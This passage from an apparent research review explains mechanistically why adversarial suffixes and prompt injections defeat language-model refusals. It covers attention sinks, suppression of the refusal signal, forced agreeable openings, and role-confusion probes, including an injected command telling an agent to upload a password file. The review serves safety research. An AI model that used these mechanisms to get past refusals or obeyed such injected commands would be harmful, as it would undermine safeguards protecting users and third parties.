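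The exact correlation may also be unreliable for two statistical reasons. Selecting suffixes with a wide range of universality can produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. In addition, the 350 suffixes in the sample came from at most 300 searches, so some must have shared a search. If suffixes from the same search resemble one another, the confidence interval understates the true uncertainty. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole pattern, especially since it also appeared on Qwen 2.5.

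Other experiments offer some support for the idea that dominance makes suffixes more universal, which a correlation alone can't show. On all three models, suffixes from searches that favored dominance were more universal on average, and suppressing the strongest contributions to the template tokens made attacks fail more often.

### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

A few tokens of gibberish can dominate a model's attention. A 2026 paper, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, connects this to attention sinks, which occur in language models even without an attack. An attention sink is a token that receives much more attention than its meaning justifies. Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks across language models, including small ones, most often at the first token of the text. Sinks emerge during pre-training, before developers train a model to chat or refuse.

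MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* explains sinks by the way a model calculates attention scores. Each head gives every available token a raw score s, then converts the raw scores into attention scores that add up to 1:

A(i) = exp(s(i)) / (sum over all available tokens k of exp(s(k)))

A head therefore can't give low attention scores to every token, even when none is useful. Sinks absorb the unused attention. They proved important in long conversations. When software deleted the oldest tokens to save memory, models began to produce gibberish. Keeping just the first four of those tokens allowed the models to process more than four million tokens.

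*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, by Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, had already traced another vulnerability to the mechanism behind attention sinks. When a user asks a language model to repeat a single word, the model often fails and writes unrelated text instead.

Because attention weights must add up to 1, a new sink takes attention away from other tokens. Suppose the exponentials of the raw scores are 3 for the request and 2 for the first token. The request then gets 3/5, or 0.6, of the attention. Adding a suffix token whose exponential is 15 raises the total to 20 and cuts the request's share to 0.15. The request's influence through this head falls to a quarter of what it was, even though the request itself hasn't changed.

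*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* shows that adversarial suffixes tend to create sinks of this kind. When the researchers amplified the sinks' influence, attack success rose by up to 276%, and when they weakened it, success fell by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so an attack that worked 10% of the time could rise to about 38%, and one that worked 50% of the time could fall to 8%. Both figures are the largest effects in the paper, so typical effects were smaller. Because the researchers intervened on the sinks directly, the results are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. The pattern appeared in several models and with several methods of producing suffixes.

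Attention sinks may also explain why one suffix can work on so many requests. A token that draws attention regardless of its meaning could do so whatever the request is about. This would fit the finding that a single request is enough to reveal differences in dominance.

Attention sinks are not a sign of authority, since punctuation marks are common sinks and have no authority over the user's instructions. Special tokens from the chat template are also common sinks, but a suffix token that draws as much attention as they do is not necessarily imitating them.

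### From attention to refusal

The attention results help explain why the refusal signal drops. The eight refusal heads that Arditi and colleagues examined shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same shift in influence across whole attention layers, at the positions that attacks depend on.

Such a shift could lower the refusal signal in two ways. The suffix could displace the request, so less information about the harmful content reaches the template tokens. It could also contribute a vector that points away from refusal.

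A two-dimensional example shows both effects. Let the refusal direction be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the request contributes (1, 2) when there is no suffix. Its contribution to refusal is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If a suffix cuts the request's attention to a quarter, as in the sink example, the request contributes (0.25, 0.5), and its contribution to refusal falls to 0.55. This happens even if the suffix contributes nothing along the refusal direction. If the suffix also contributes (3, −3), it adds 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.6, which brings the total to −0.05 and eliminates the refusal signal.

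Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the request had a very low dominance score in successful attacks, which supports displacement. The sink study supports an active push, because sink tokens changed the residual stream along the refusal direction, and these changes accumulated over the layers and suppressed refusal. The two probably work together, although we don't know how much each contributes.

This account also helps explain how a model could detect harm in a request and still comply. The information about harm that the model computes at the request's tokens remains there when a suffix follows. The attack only has to keep enough of it from reaching the point where the model begins its reply. Yin and colleagues found heads that continue to signal harm during a successful attack, which is compatible with this explanation.

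A suffix could weaken the influence of a system message in the same way. *AttnGCG*, a study of GCG attacks, found that these attacks tend to be less effective when models attend more to system prompts written to keep them safe. Successful suffixes may draw attention away from the system prompt, or models that respond strongly to such prompts may be harder to attack for other reasons. Ben-Tov and colleagues' main experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because Gemma 2's chat template has no system role. Even if a suffix did draw attention away from a system message, the model might still represent that message as having higher priority than the user's.

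### Larger models and other attacks

The most detailed evidence comes from a model with about two billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Çakar (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found that smaller models remained vulnerable to suffixes while larger ones resisted them at the amount of computation tested. A successful attack on a larger model might need a more dominant suffix, or larger models might refuse even when a suffix dominates attention. The second explanation would be more likely if the suffixes that failed against larger models had high dominance scores.

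Ben-Tov and colleagues also concentrated on GCG, but the shift in attention may be broader. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) found in *Attention Slipping* that attention moves away from the unsafe request in several kinds of jailbreak. These attacks may not all work the same way as GCG, though, because a long, readable jailbreak could draw attention for ordinary reasons, such as containing detailed instructions that the model needs to follow.

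### Magnitude without content

The dominance score is also a poor guide to what a suffix contributes. In the example with a total of (4, 1), reversing the sign of every contribution would leave all the dominance scores unchanged, including the suffix's 0.76. But with the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), the suffix's original contribution of (3, 1) adds 2.6 to refusal, which would make the model more likely to refuse, whereas the reversed contribution of (−3, −1) subtracts 2.6, which would make it less likely to refuse.

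Ben-Tov and colleagues took a step toward measuring what suffixes contribute as well as how much. They subtracted the average attention output in failed attacks from the average in successful ones, then measured dominance along the resulting direction. This version of the score had a similar relationship to universality, so effective suffixes seem to have something in common beyond the size of their contributions. They left it to future work to examine which directions the suffixes amplify and how these relate to earlier findings about refusal.

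They also left open the role of the small networks that process each position between attention layers. These networks could substantially change a suffix's contribution before the model begins its reply. Because the dominance score ignores content, it can't show whether a suffix contributes information about who is speaking.

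## Whether suffixes work by copying or by forcing an opening

A suffix dominates attention at the last template tokens and weakens the refusal signal there. Neither effect explains how gibberish makes a phrase like "Sure, here is" likely. The model might copy the phrase, or something close to it, from the suffix. It is also possible that the phrase's source matters little, because once the model has begun by agreeing, it continues to comply.

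### Heads that continue a repeated sequence

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model repeat sequences from earlier in the text. If A was followed by B, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. For example, once a letter has mentioned "Dr. Okafor", the head raises the probability of "Okafor" after the next "Dr."

The lookup takes two steps. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, so B's position records that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to the position with that record and makes B more likely as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because B and the second A have no information in common at the start. This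 description comes from very small models, and the mechanism is more complex in larger ones, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research.

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence twice. The model can predict the second half only by copying, so for each token in the repeat, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if this attention averages above 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

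### Copying tokens and copying concepts

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy concepts. A concept induction head copies a whole word or name, even one split into several tokens. It attends to the last of those tokens, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole.

The researchers separated token heads from concept heads by patching. They ran a model on a prompt with a repeated sequence, copied one head's output into a prompt without the repetition, and checked which tokens became more likely. A token head promotes the next token, while a concept head promotes tokens further ahead. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and a concept head patched just before the word already promotes "ax". The top heads of each kind barely overlapped in four models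 of about seven billion parameters, all without chat training.

Removing the two kinds of heads damaged different abilities. Without its token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words. Removing its concept heads made it worse at translation and synonyms, but it still copied text exactly. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence when asked to repeat it word for word.

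### The copying hypothesis

GCG favors any string that makes the agreeable opening likely, so its search might find tokens that induction heads copy into the reply. The simplest such tokens would be fragments of the opening itself. An appendix to *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) shows six long examples of suffixes. Two contain the letters of "sure" and two others contain "accept". This only hints at copying, because six chosen examples don't show how common such fragments are, and a word can make related words more likely without being copied.

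If the hypothesis is right, replacing the fragments with unrelated tokens should weaken a suffix more than replacing other parts of it. Removing token induction heads should also make suffixes fail more often than removing the same number of other heads. If concept heads do the copying, a translated fragment should work about as well as the original.

The strict A B ... A rule looks doubtful as an explanation. The reply's first word is decided at the last template token, which a suffix doesn't normally contain, so an induction head there has nothing in the suffix to match. Once the reply has begun, one of its words may also occur in the suffix and allow a match, but most attacks still worked when Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the reply to the suffix. If copying matters, it probably happens at the template tokens and relies on a looser kind of match.

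### The nearest experiments

No published study seems to have scored attention heads for induction and then measured or removed them while the model processed an optimized suffix, so the copying idea is still a hypothesis.

Mehrbod and colleagues came closest, using Llama 2 7B Chat and suffixes from an improved version of GCG. The model has about 1.6 million connections between its components, and the researchers trained a mask to find a small subset that could produce the agreeable opening by itself. They then removed a subset containing 5% of the connections while the model chose the first token of its reply, and used the intact model to generate the rest.

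| First token chosen by | Refusals, general harmful requests | Refusals, hacking and theft requests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 28% |
| Model without the subset found from a one-token opening | 54% | 36% |
| Model without the subset found from a three-token opening | 80% | 48% |

Forcing a random first token brought back more than a quarter of the refusals, even with the suffix still in the prompt. Removing the connections brought back more, but it may have damaged the model broadly. The altered model almost always began with the same output, and it produced nonsense when it wrote whole replies. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test it on other tasks, and they compared it with the random first token rather than with a model missing a random 5% of its connections.

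*ASGuard* (2025), a study of repairs, lists attention heads linked to GCG suffixes. Measuring those heads' induction scores would be an easy first step toward testing whether the suffixes work by copying.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a readable jailbreak that prompts the model to continue a text. They called a head a "continuation head" if switching it off made the attack fail more often, and a "safety head" if switching it off made the attack succeed more often. Because the labels depend only on these effects, a continuation head need not copy anything, despite the name. On one set of requests, amplifying three continuation heads in Llama 2 7B raised the attack's success rate from 16.0% to 64.2%, while amplifying three safety heads lowered it to 4.4%. Deng and colleagues leave optimized suffixes to future work.

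### An ablation that would test it

A direct test would begin by scoring every attention head in a chat model for token and concept copying. The researcher could use Feucht and colleagues' patching method, but not their lists of heads, because chat training may have changed what the heads do. The researcher would then collect requests that the model refuses on their own but answers when a GCG suffix is added, and replace the outputs of the top copying heads with their average outputs on ordinary text. Replacing them only at the template tokens would test whether copying starts the agreeable reply, while replacing them only during the reply would test whether copying sustains it.

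The outcome should distinguish refusals from incoherent answers. Both count as failed attacks, but an incoherent answer may only mean that the model is broken. Several controls would also be needed:

| Control | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Remove equally many random heads from the same layers | Any removal of this size stops the attack |
| Remove heads that attend strongly to the suffix but don't copy | Attention to the suffix matters, not copying |
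| Test nonsense copying and translation | The removal missed its target or damaged other abilities |
| Test harmless requests without a suffix | The model now refuses everything |
| Replace fragments of the opening in the suffix | The heads matter for some reason other than those fragments |

Even a clear ablation result could be misleading. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) lists misattributed causes among the known problems with ablation. It also describes copy-suppression heads, which make repetition less likely and often interact with induction heads, so removing one kind could change what the other does. A useful check would be to patch the copying heads' outputs from a successful attack into a failed one and see whether it then works.

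There is some reason to doubt that suffixes work by copying. Yin and colleagues made models comply by suppressing a few attention heads, using prompts that had no suffix to copy an opening from. A model can therefore comply without copying, though real suffixes may still exploit it.

### The forced-opening account

Anthropic researchers give a version of the rival account in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Optimized strings are hard for this theory to explain, and the researchers doubt that the model represents the Assistant as more willing to help someone who types gibberish.

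They believe the string probably exploits a "bug" in the underlying model that makes it begin its reply compliantly. After that opening, the Assistant is most likely to continue complying. They compare this to changing a character's behavior by getting the story's author drunk. They report no experiment testing this explanation.

Good evidence supports the second half of this account. In a prefilled reply, software writes the first words of the assistant's turn and the model continues from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 study, tested prefilled replies on four small chat models. An agreeable opening cut Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The opening comes after the prompt, so it could not have changed the model's representation of harm at the end of the prompt.

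The study then blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the study blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens. Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect. So the opening keeps the model complying partly because the model continues to attend to it while generating the next few words.

The same intervention on a version of Qwen without safety training reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Since that model had no trained refusal to suppress, most of the opening's effect seems to come from ordinary prediction, in which the model continues the text before it. But an agreeable opening isn't enough by itself. When the opening led into a poem, none of the replies contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the usual opening.

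Refusal fails early in these replies. Adding a vector representing harm to the supplied opening and roughly the next seven tokens brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout the measured part of the reply. Adding it to the later half alone, at double strength, brought back only 6%.

### When the opening is already there

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes matter only because they produce an agreeable opening. They prefilled such an opening in Gemma 2 2B's responses and compared the suffixes with meaningless filler that doesn't work as an attack. Many of the suffixes still made harmful answers more likely, which suggests that they do more than produce the opening.

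They also repeated their attention knockout with the opening in place. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens made more than 60% of the successful attacks fail. The suffix had evidently changed something at those tokens that still mattered when the response already began with agreement. Blocking other paths from the suffix had less effect, although those paths may also carry less attention.

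In a related test, the researchers blocked the path and forced the reply to begin with neutral tokens or with "Sure", and nearly every attack failed. A full agreeable opening therefore seems to protect an attack better than a single word does. Similarly, the prefill study found that adding the harm vector restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word opening, but in no more than 12% after a long opening that promised detailed steps. A suffix may need to do more or less beyond producing the opening, depending on how far that opening commits the model to an answer.

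According to the forced-opening account, GCG attacks that fail after an agreeable opening do so because the opening had too little influence on the rest of the response. The account doesn't explain why the opening has less influence with some suffixes than with others.

### What universality does and doesn't rule out

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* similarly suggests, based on how widely suffixes work, that some directly deactivate a "safety feature" in the model rather than simply forcing it to repeat a target string. The set of single-request suffixes that produced the 92% result on Llama 2 also included some that worked on 86% of harmful requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

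When one suffix works on many requests, that is good evidence against the kind of copying in which the suffix contains the whole target phrase. The opening that GCG aims for usually restates the request, so a suffix that worked by containing it should fail on other topics. Universality is weaker evidence against forced openings in general, because a suffix that made "Sure" likely after any request would also be universal, with no safety feature involved. The prefilled-reply tests are more informative here because they hold the opening fixed.

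### Suffixes that carry an ordinary style

In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that suffixes may carry ordinary features and aren't mere glitches. They use "feature" to mean a recognizable pattern in the replies, such as a format, not a unit in a sparse autoencoder. They optimized suffixes on harmless questions and answers so that models would reply in numbered points or in verse, then added the same suffixes to 520 harmful requests.

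| Suffix | Llama 2 7B: style appears on harmless prompts | Llama 2 7B: harmful answers | Mistral 7B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.3% |
| Verse | 88.4% | 0.0% | 66.8% |

Both suffixes produced their style about equally often on Llama 2, but only the one for numbered points undermined refusal, so a strong effect on style is not enough to undermine it. Zhao and colleagues also compared the model's final activations for the request alone, the suffix alone, and the two together, using versions of the suffixes made of freely chosen vectors instead of real tokens. For numbered points, the combined activations correlated more with the suffix's (0.78) than with the request's (0.47). For verse, they correlated more with the request's (0.95) than with the suffix's (0.54). This fits the finding that effective suffixes displace the request.

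The format may also matter. A model can refuse in verse, but a reply that begins with the first point of a list has already started to answer. Numbered points may therefore force an opening even when the reply contains no words of agreement.

Zhao and colleagues also optimized suffixes on harmful requests and answers, and some of these also affected the style of the model's replies. One made the model answer more than half of the harmless prompts in the style of a BASIC computer program. But their method trains on a target reply for each of many prompts, while GCG usually targets only the opening of a reply, so GCG suffixes may be less likely to pick up a style.

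### Which accounts fit together

A suffix could work both by copying and by forcing an opening. Induction heads could help produce the opening, and ordinary prediction could then continue it. A suffix could also carry a harmless style and weaken refusal at the same time, as the suffix for numbered points apparently does.

Most of the suffixes tested on Gemma 2 do not work only through the opening they produce. The same results count against copying as a complete explanation if the model copies only the opening. They count less against Marks and colleagues' broader theory, because a suffix could also corrupt the model's simulation of the Assistant in other ways.

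The idea that suffixes disable a refusal signal fits the prefilled results better. If a suffix leaves little of that signal in the template tokens, the model is less likely to return to refusing after the opening, and blocking the suffix's path to those tokens would restore the signal. Researchers could test this by supplying the same opening with and without a suffix and comparing the refusal signal over the first few tokens the model writes.

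## How models represent who is speaking

Ye and colleagues developed role probes to measure which role a model attributes text to, which the experiments on refusal, attention and copying could not do. They used the probes to argue that prompt injections succeed through role confusion, in which a model represents text as coming from a role it only resembles and gives it that role's authority. Their evidence comes from injected commands and forged reasoning, but researchers can apply the same probes to optimized strings. Researchers still disagree about whether what the probes measure causes models to comply.

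### Training a probe on role tags alone

In ordinary conversations, writing style correlates with role tags (the chat template's markers for each role). User text often contains questions, and reasoning text contains many terse remarks about what the user wants. A probe trained on such conversations could therefore label most user text correctly by learning to recognize questions.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by training the probe on text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of every passage, one for each type of tag (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). An advertisement for a barbecue class would appear once under each label, so its content could not help the probe choose between them.

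Position could also have revealed which role each copy was in. Many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, before the final answer, so the assistant copies would have started later than the others. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning block and added matching filler to the start of the other copies.

The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, a standard classifier for more than two categories. For the activation h at one token, the probability of role r is

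P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / (sum over all roles k of exp(w_k · h + b_k))

where the vector w_r and the number b_r are learned in training. The probability of the user role is the token's user score, which Ye and colleagues call "Userness", and the other roles have scores of the same kind. The scores add up to 1, so the probe has to assign a role even to text that the model doesn't represent as belonging to any of them.

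Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, left out the tag tokens, and mostly report results from the middle layers. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and also identified roles in real conversations. The check on conversations guards against probes that exploit quirks of the training set. But in real conversations the style of a text matches its tags, so this check can't show which of the two a probe responds to.

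The method needs roles that a linear probe can separate. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell report in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026) that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but reasoning text was separable in fewer models. All the roles were especially easy to separate in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Most of the detailed experiments use that model, so their results may be cleaner than they would be in other models.

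### Correct, missing and false tags

Ye and colleagues first ran gpt-oss-20b on a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model processed the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything wrapped in user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored for its original role.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
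| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, even though the probe had learned only how tags affect activations. Even inside user tags, the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning tag and a reasoning-like style activate the same internal feature, and that the style activates it more strongly.

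The researchers then tested four open models on 200 real conversations. Each model rewrote the assistant's replies in its own style. In one condition, the researchers imitated a prompt injection by wrapping the whole conversation in tool tags, since a command hidden in a web page reaches an agent inside those tags. If tags determined the scores, user-style text would have had a user score near zero.

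| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags had even less effect on assistant-style text, which kept assistant scores of 85% to 98%. Style outweighed tags from the early layers through the later ones.

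### What the tags still contribute

The scores don't fully support Ye and colleagues' claim that, to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one." On gpt-oss-20b, switching from user to tool tags lowered the probe's odds for the user role from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. These odds are rough because they come from averages over many tokens, but the tag clearly had an effect. On gpt-oss-120b, the change was much smaller, from about 7.5 to 1 to 5.8 to 1.

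Style can outweigh a tag in a probe's output even when the tag still changes the model's representation. Suppose the representation has two numbers and the probe reads only the first, treating positive values as reasoning and negative values as user text. A reasoning tag adds (1, 0), a user tag adds (−1, 0), and a reasoning-like style adds (3, 4). Genuine reasoning is then at (4, 4), and forged reasoning in the user's turn is at (2, 4). The probe labels both as reasoning, but because the points differ, a probe trained to compare tags on reasoning-style text could separate them, and so could later layers of the model. The style's larger effect is on the second number, which this probe ignores. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tag and style are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections".

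There is good evidence that models can use the tag when style gives no clue. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same neutral description in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages when asked who had written them. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, answered "you" for 77% of its own messages and almost none of the user's.

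Li and colleagues then tested whether the models use this difference. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less. Swapping the values along eight random directions had a smaller effect.

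Models also played a guessing game in which the correct move depended on who had written an earlier message, though they were never asked who wrote it. Before any edit, gpt-oss-20b always took the correct part. When its own message was given the user's values, it took the other part in 36% or 53% of games, depending on the wording of the rules. The opposite swap had this effect in 56% or 72% of games, while edits along random directions changed the outcome in at most 2%. The text was identical in both versions, so only the tag and its accompanying formatting could make the swapped values differ.

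This is better causal evidence about roles than any injection experiment provides, but it concerns the difference between a model's own words and everyone else's. The models distinguished much less sharply between user and system messages, the two roles that the instruction hierarchy depends on telling apart. Moving a description from one to the other typically changed the model's predictions only 1.2 to 2.9 times as much as changing a single ordinary word in the sentence before it. However, the descriptions contained no instructions, and models may separate the roles more sharply when there are instructions to follow.

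### Early text and the system role

System text almost always comes first in a conversation, so a model could learn to identify it by position. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b by removing the tags from 200 conversations, shuffling the turns, and inserting the model's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in.

Untagged text at the beginning had a system score of nearly 100%, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The real system prompt scored 5%, about the same as the untagged text just before it. Even when the researchers put the system prompt at the start, its score dropped quickly as the text went on. The probe could not have learned to link position with the system score from its training data, because every tag appeared at the same positions there.

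The probe's training data included no untagged text, so the nearly 100% figure is less reliable than the 5% for a correctly tagged prompt. Ye and colleagues also ran this test on only one model, and they note that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

Position also affects behavior, according to *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025). The study moved the key instruction in a system prompt further from the start, either by inserting empty tokens or by changing the position numbers given to the model. The further the instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. Changing the position numbers leaves the words and tags unchanged, so distance itself has an effect.

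Ye and colleagues use this to explain why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, and why swapping instructions between system and user messages often leaves the output unchanged. If the activations barely reflect the swap, the model has little basis for changing its output. Scores from the same probes also help predict whether gpt-oss-20b will follow a user's instruction over a conflicting one in the system prompt.

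### Role scores and successful attacks

In one test of whether role scores affect behavior, Ye and colleagues added text imitating a model's own reasoning to harmful requests. Models complied far more often than when the added text made the same argument in plain wording. The latest models from the same companies mostly resist this attack. Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to models learning to treat text that sounds like reasoning as suspect, and doubt that the models have become better at identifying roles.

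Rewording an argument changes many things at once, so Ye and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which they kept an injected command identical and varied only the text around it. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. They wrote 212 frames for the command. Some stated who had written it, some imitated the role markers of other companies' chat templates, and 30 gave no hint of a role.

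The frames changed the user score of the command's own tokens. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all frames but all of the top 5% by user score. Text claiming that the user wrote the command, which any attacker can add, therefore moved the activations in the same direction as a real user tag.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials and grouped them by user score, which they measured before the agent wrote anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. They also fitted a regression to check whether the score was merely standing in for the declared role:

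log odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × (user score) + 0.84 (if the frame declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool)

Frames that declare an assistant are the baseline. With the declared role held fixed, a user score 0.1 higher multiplies the odds of success by exp(0.601), or about 1.8, with an uncertainty range of about 1.4 to 2.4. The score therefore adds information beyond the declared role.

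Declaring a user also multiplies the odds by 2.3 even when the user score is the same. If declarations worked only by changing the role that the model represents, and the probe measured that role perfectly, this figure should be close to 1. The excess could come from measurement error in the probe, or declarations could work partly by some other route. The regression can't separate these explanations.

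In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found similar associations in two newer models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They fitted role probes to both models and measured the system scores of injected and harmless prompts in the same format. A randomly chosen successful attack had a higher system score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. The difference between successful and failed attacks is therefore clear on Qwen but slight on Gemma. The agent trials measured user scores instead of system scores.

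### A failed control and an unspecific patch

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks models to find their weaknesses), rebuilt the forged-reasoning experiments on gpt-oss-20b using one consumer graphics card. The main results came out in the same direction, but Mogford questioned the explanation. The role score could predict compliance without causing it, because style might both raise the score and make the model comply.

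Steering can test this because it changes the activations without changing the text. Mogford took 16 harmful requests, wrote one version of each with forged reasoning and another with that reasoning plainly reworded, and steered along the probe's reasoning direction. The reasoning score moved as intended, but the success rate didn't. When both versions scored about 0.93, the forged one succeeded 75% of the time and the plain one 25%. This seemed to show that the score didn't influence compliance.

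Mogford then ran a positive control to check whether the experiment could detect an effect at all. This time the steering direction was the average difference between attacks that had succeeded and attacks that the model had refused, so steering along it should have changed the outcome. Steering the plain version toward success lowered its success rate from 25% to 19%, a change of one request out of 16. Steering the forged version toward refusal lowered its rate from 75% to 62%, a change of two requests. Because even a direction designed to change the model's behavior barely did so, Mogford withdrew the earlier conclusion.

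A probe's direction may also be a poor choice for steering. Suppose becoming more reasoning-like moves an activation by (1, 3), but the second coordinate also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A classifier would then rely mainly on the first coordinate, so its direction would be close to (1, 0). Steering along (1, 0) would raise the reasoning score but leave out the change in the second coordinate, which is normally the larger one.

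Patching had a larger effect on behavior: when Mogford copied the activations for the plain version into the run with forged reasoning, at three layers, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much. When Mogford patched only the part of the activations that the role probe reads, the change was too small to matter, and amplifying it had no more effect than an equally amplified random patch. The attack may have failed simply because the patch disrupted the run. Patching a model to restore refusal after a prefilled opening had the same problem.

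Mogford thinks two other results suggest that role is correlated with the behavior but doesn't cause it. One is that about 95% of the difference between the activations for forged and plain text lies outside the probe's role axis. Rewording the text therefore changes much more than the role score, but a small component can still control behavior, as the refusal direction does.

The role score also stopped predicting success when Mogford compared texts of the same style. This could be because style caused both the score and the success, or because there were only 16 requests and their scores varied little within each style. In the agent trials, which had more variation, the user score still predicted success among frames that all attributed the command to the user.

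### The instrumental-variables argument

In a comment on Mogford's replication, Ye agreed that the probe's directions are downstream measurements, not the vector that causes behavior. Ye added that the team's own steering looked promising at first but did not prove robust. Ye said the paper's claim is that role confusion itself causes injections to succeed, however imperfectly a probe measures it.

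The argument for that claim borrows from economics. When researchers can't control a cause directly, they sometimes use an instrument, something that they can vary and that changes the outcome only by changing the cause. Here the instrument is the frame around the command, the cause is the role that the model represents, and the outcome is whether the attack succeeds. Ye's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

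1. The command never changes, only its frame.
2. The command's user score, a proxy for the represented role, rises together with the success rate.
3. Either the role affects success, or success affects the role, or some third factor affects both.
4. Success can't affect the role, because the probe takes its measurement before the agent acts.
5. A third factor would have to vary with the real tags when the text is the same, respond to false declarations, and influence compliance. Any factor that does all of this is role identity or a component of it.

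The last step assumes that one internal factor must produce both the score and the compliance, but the frame could produce them separately, by changing one feature that the probe reads and another that makes the agent comply. The second feature wouldn't need to vary with real tags, because the first would already account for the score. For example, markers around a command might make the agent comply by making the command stand out from the rest of the web page. Prominence alone can't explain why frames that declare a user do better than similar frames that declare a tool, but a frame could have other side effects that depend on the declared role.

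Economists call the missing assumption the exclusion restriction. The usual estimate is

effect of role on success = (change in success caused by the frame) / (change in role caused by the frame)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that declaring a user raises the user score from 0.2 to 0.6 and the success rate from 10% to 50%. The estimated effect is 0.4/0.4 = 1, or one percentage point of success for each percentage point of user score. But if 30 of the 40 points of extra success did not come through the user score, the true effect would be 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the data would look the same. Ye and colleagues chose frames at random, which keeps the frames from being systematically matched with easier or harder web pages but can't guarantee that a frame affects success only through the user score.

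It is also unclear what counts as role, because a feature representing "this is an instruction to carry out" would satisfy all of Ye's conditions. Real user tags make a model more likely to read text as an instruction, false declarations could do the same, and that reading would certainly influence compliance. Ye would presumably call the feature a component of role identity, but a text's source and its status as an instruction can differ, as when a user quotes a letter.

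### Instructions and data from the same user

Models do represent the difference between a command they are asked to carry out and one they are given as data. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of user messages containing the same command, one asking the model to carry it out and the other asking it to summarize the command as a note. Both messages had the same role tag. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did so even when the researchers reversed the association between quotation marks and data that the probe had seen in training. Llama 3.1 8B gave almost the same result.

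Yu and colleagues also tested whether the direction separating instructions from data (the role direction) affects Qwen's behavior. They took pairs of prompts that called for different tools, such as a weather lookup and a calculator, and copied activations from one prompt into the other just before the model chose a tool. In layers 18 to 22, copying only the component along the role direction changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying everything except that component changed it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, copying only the role component never changed the choice.

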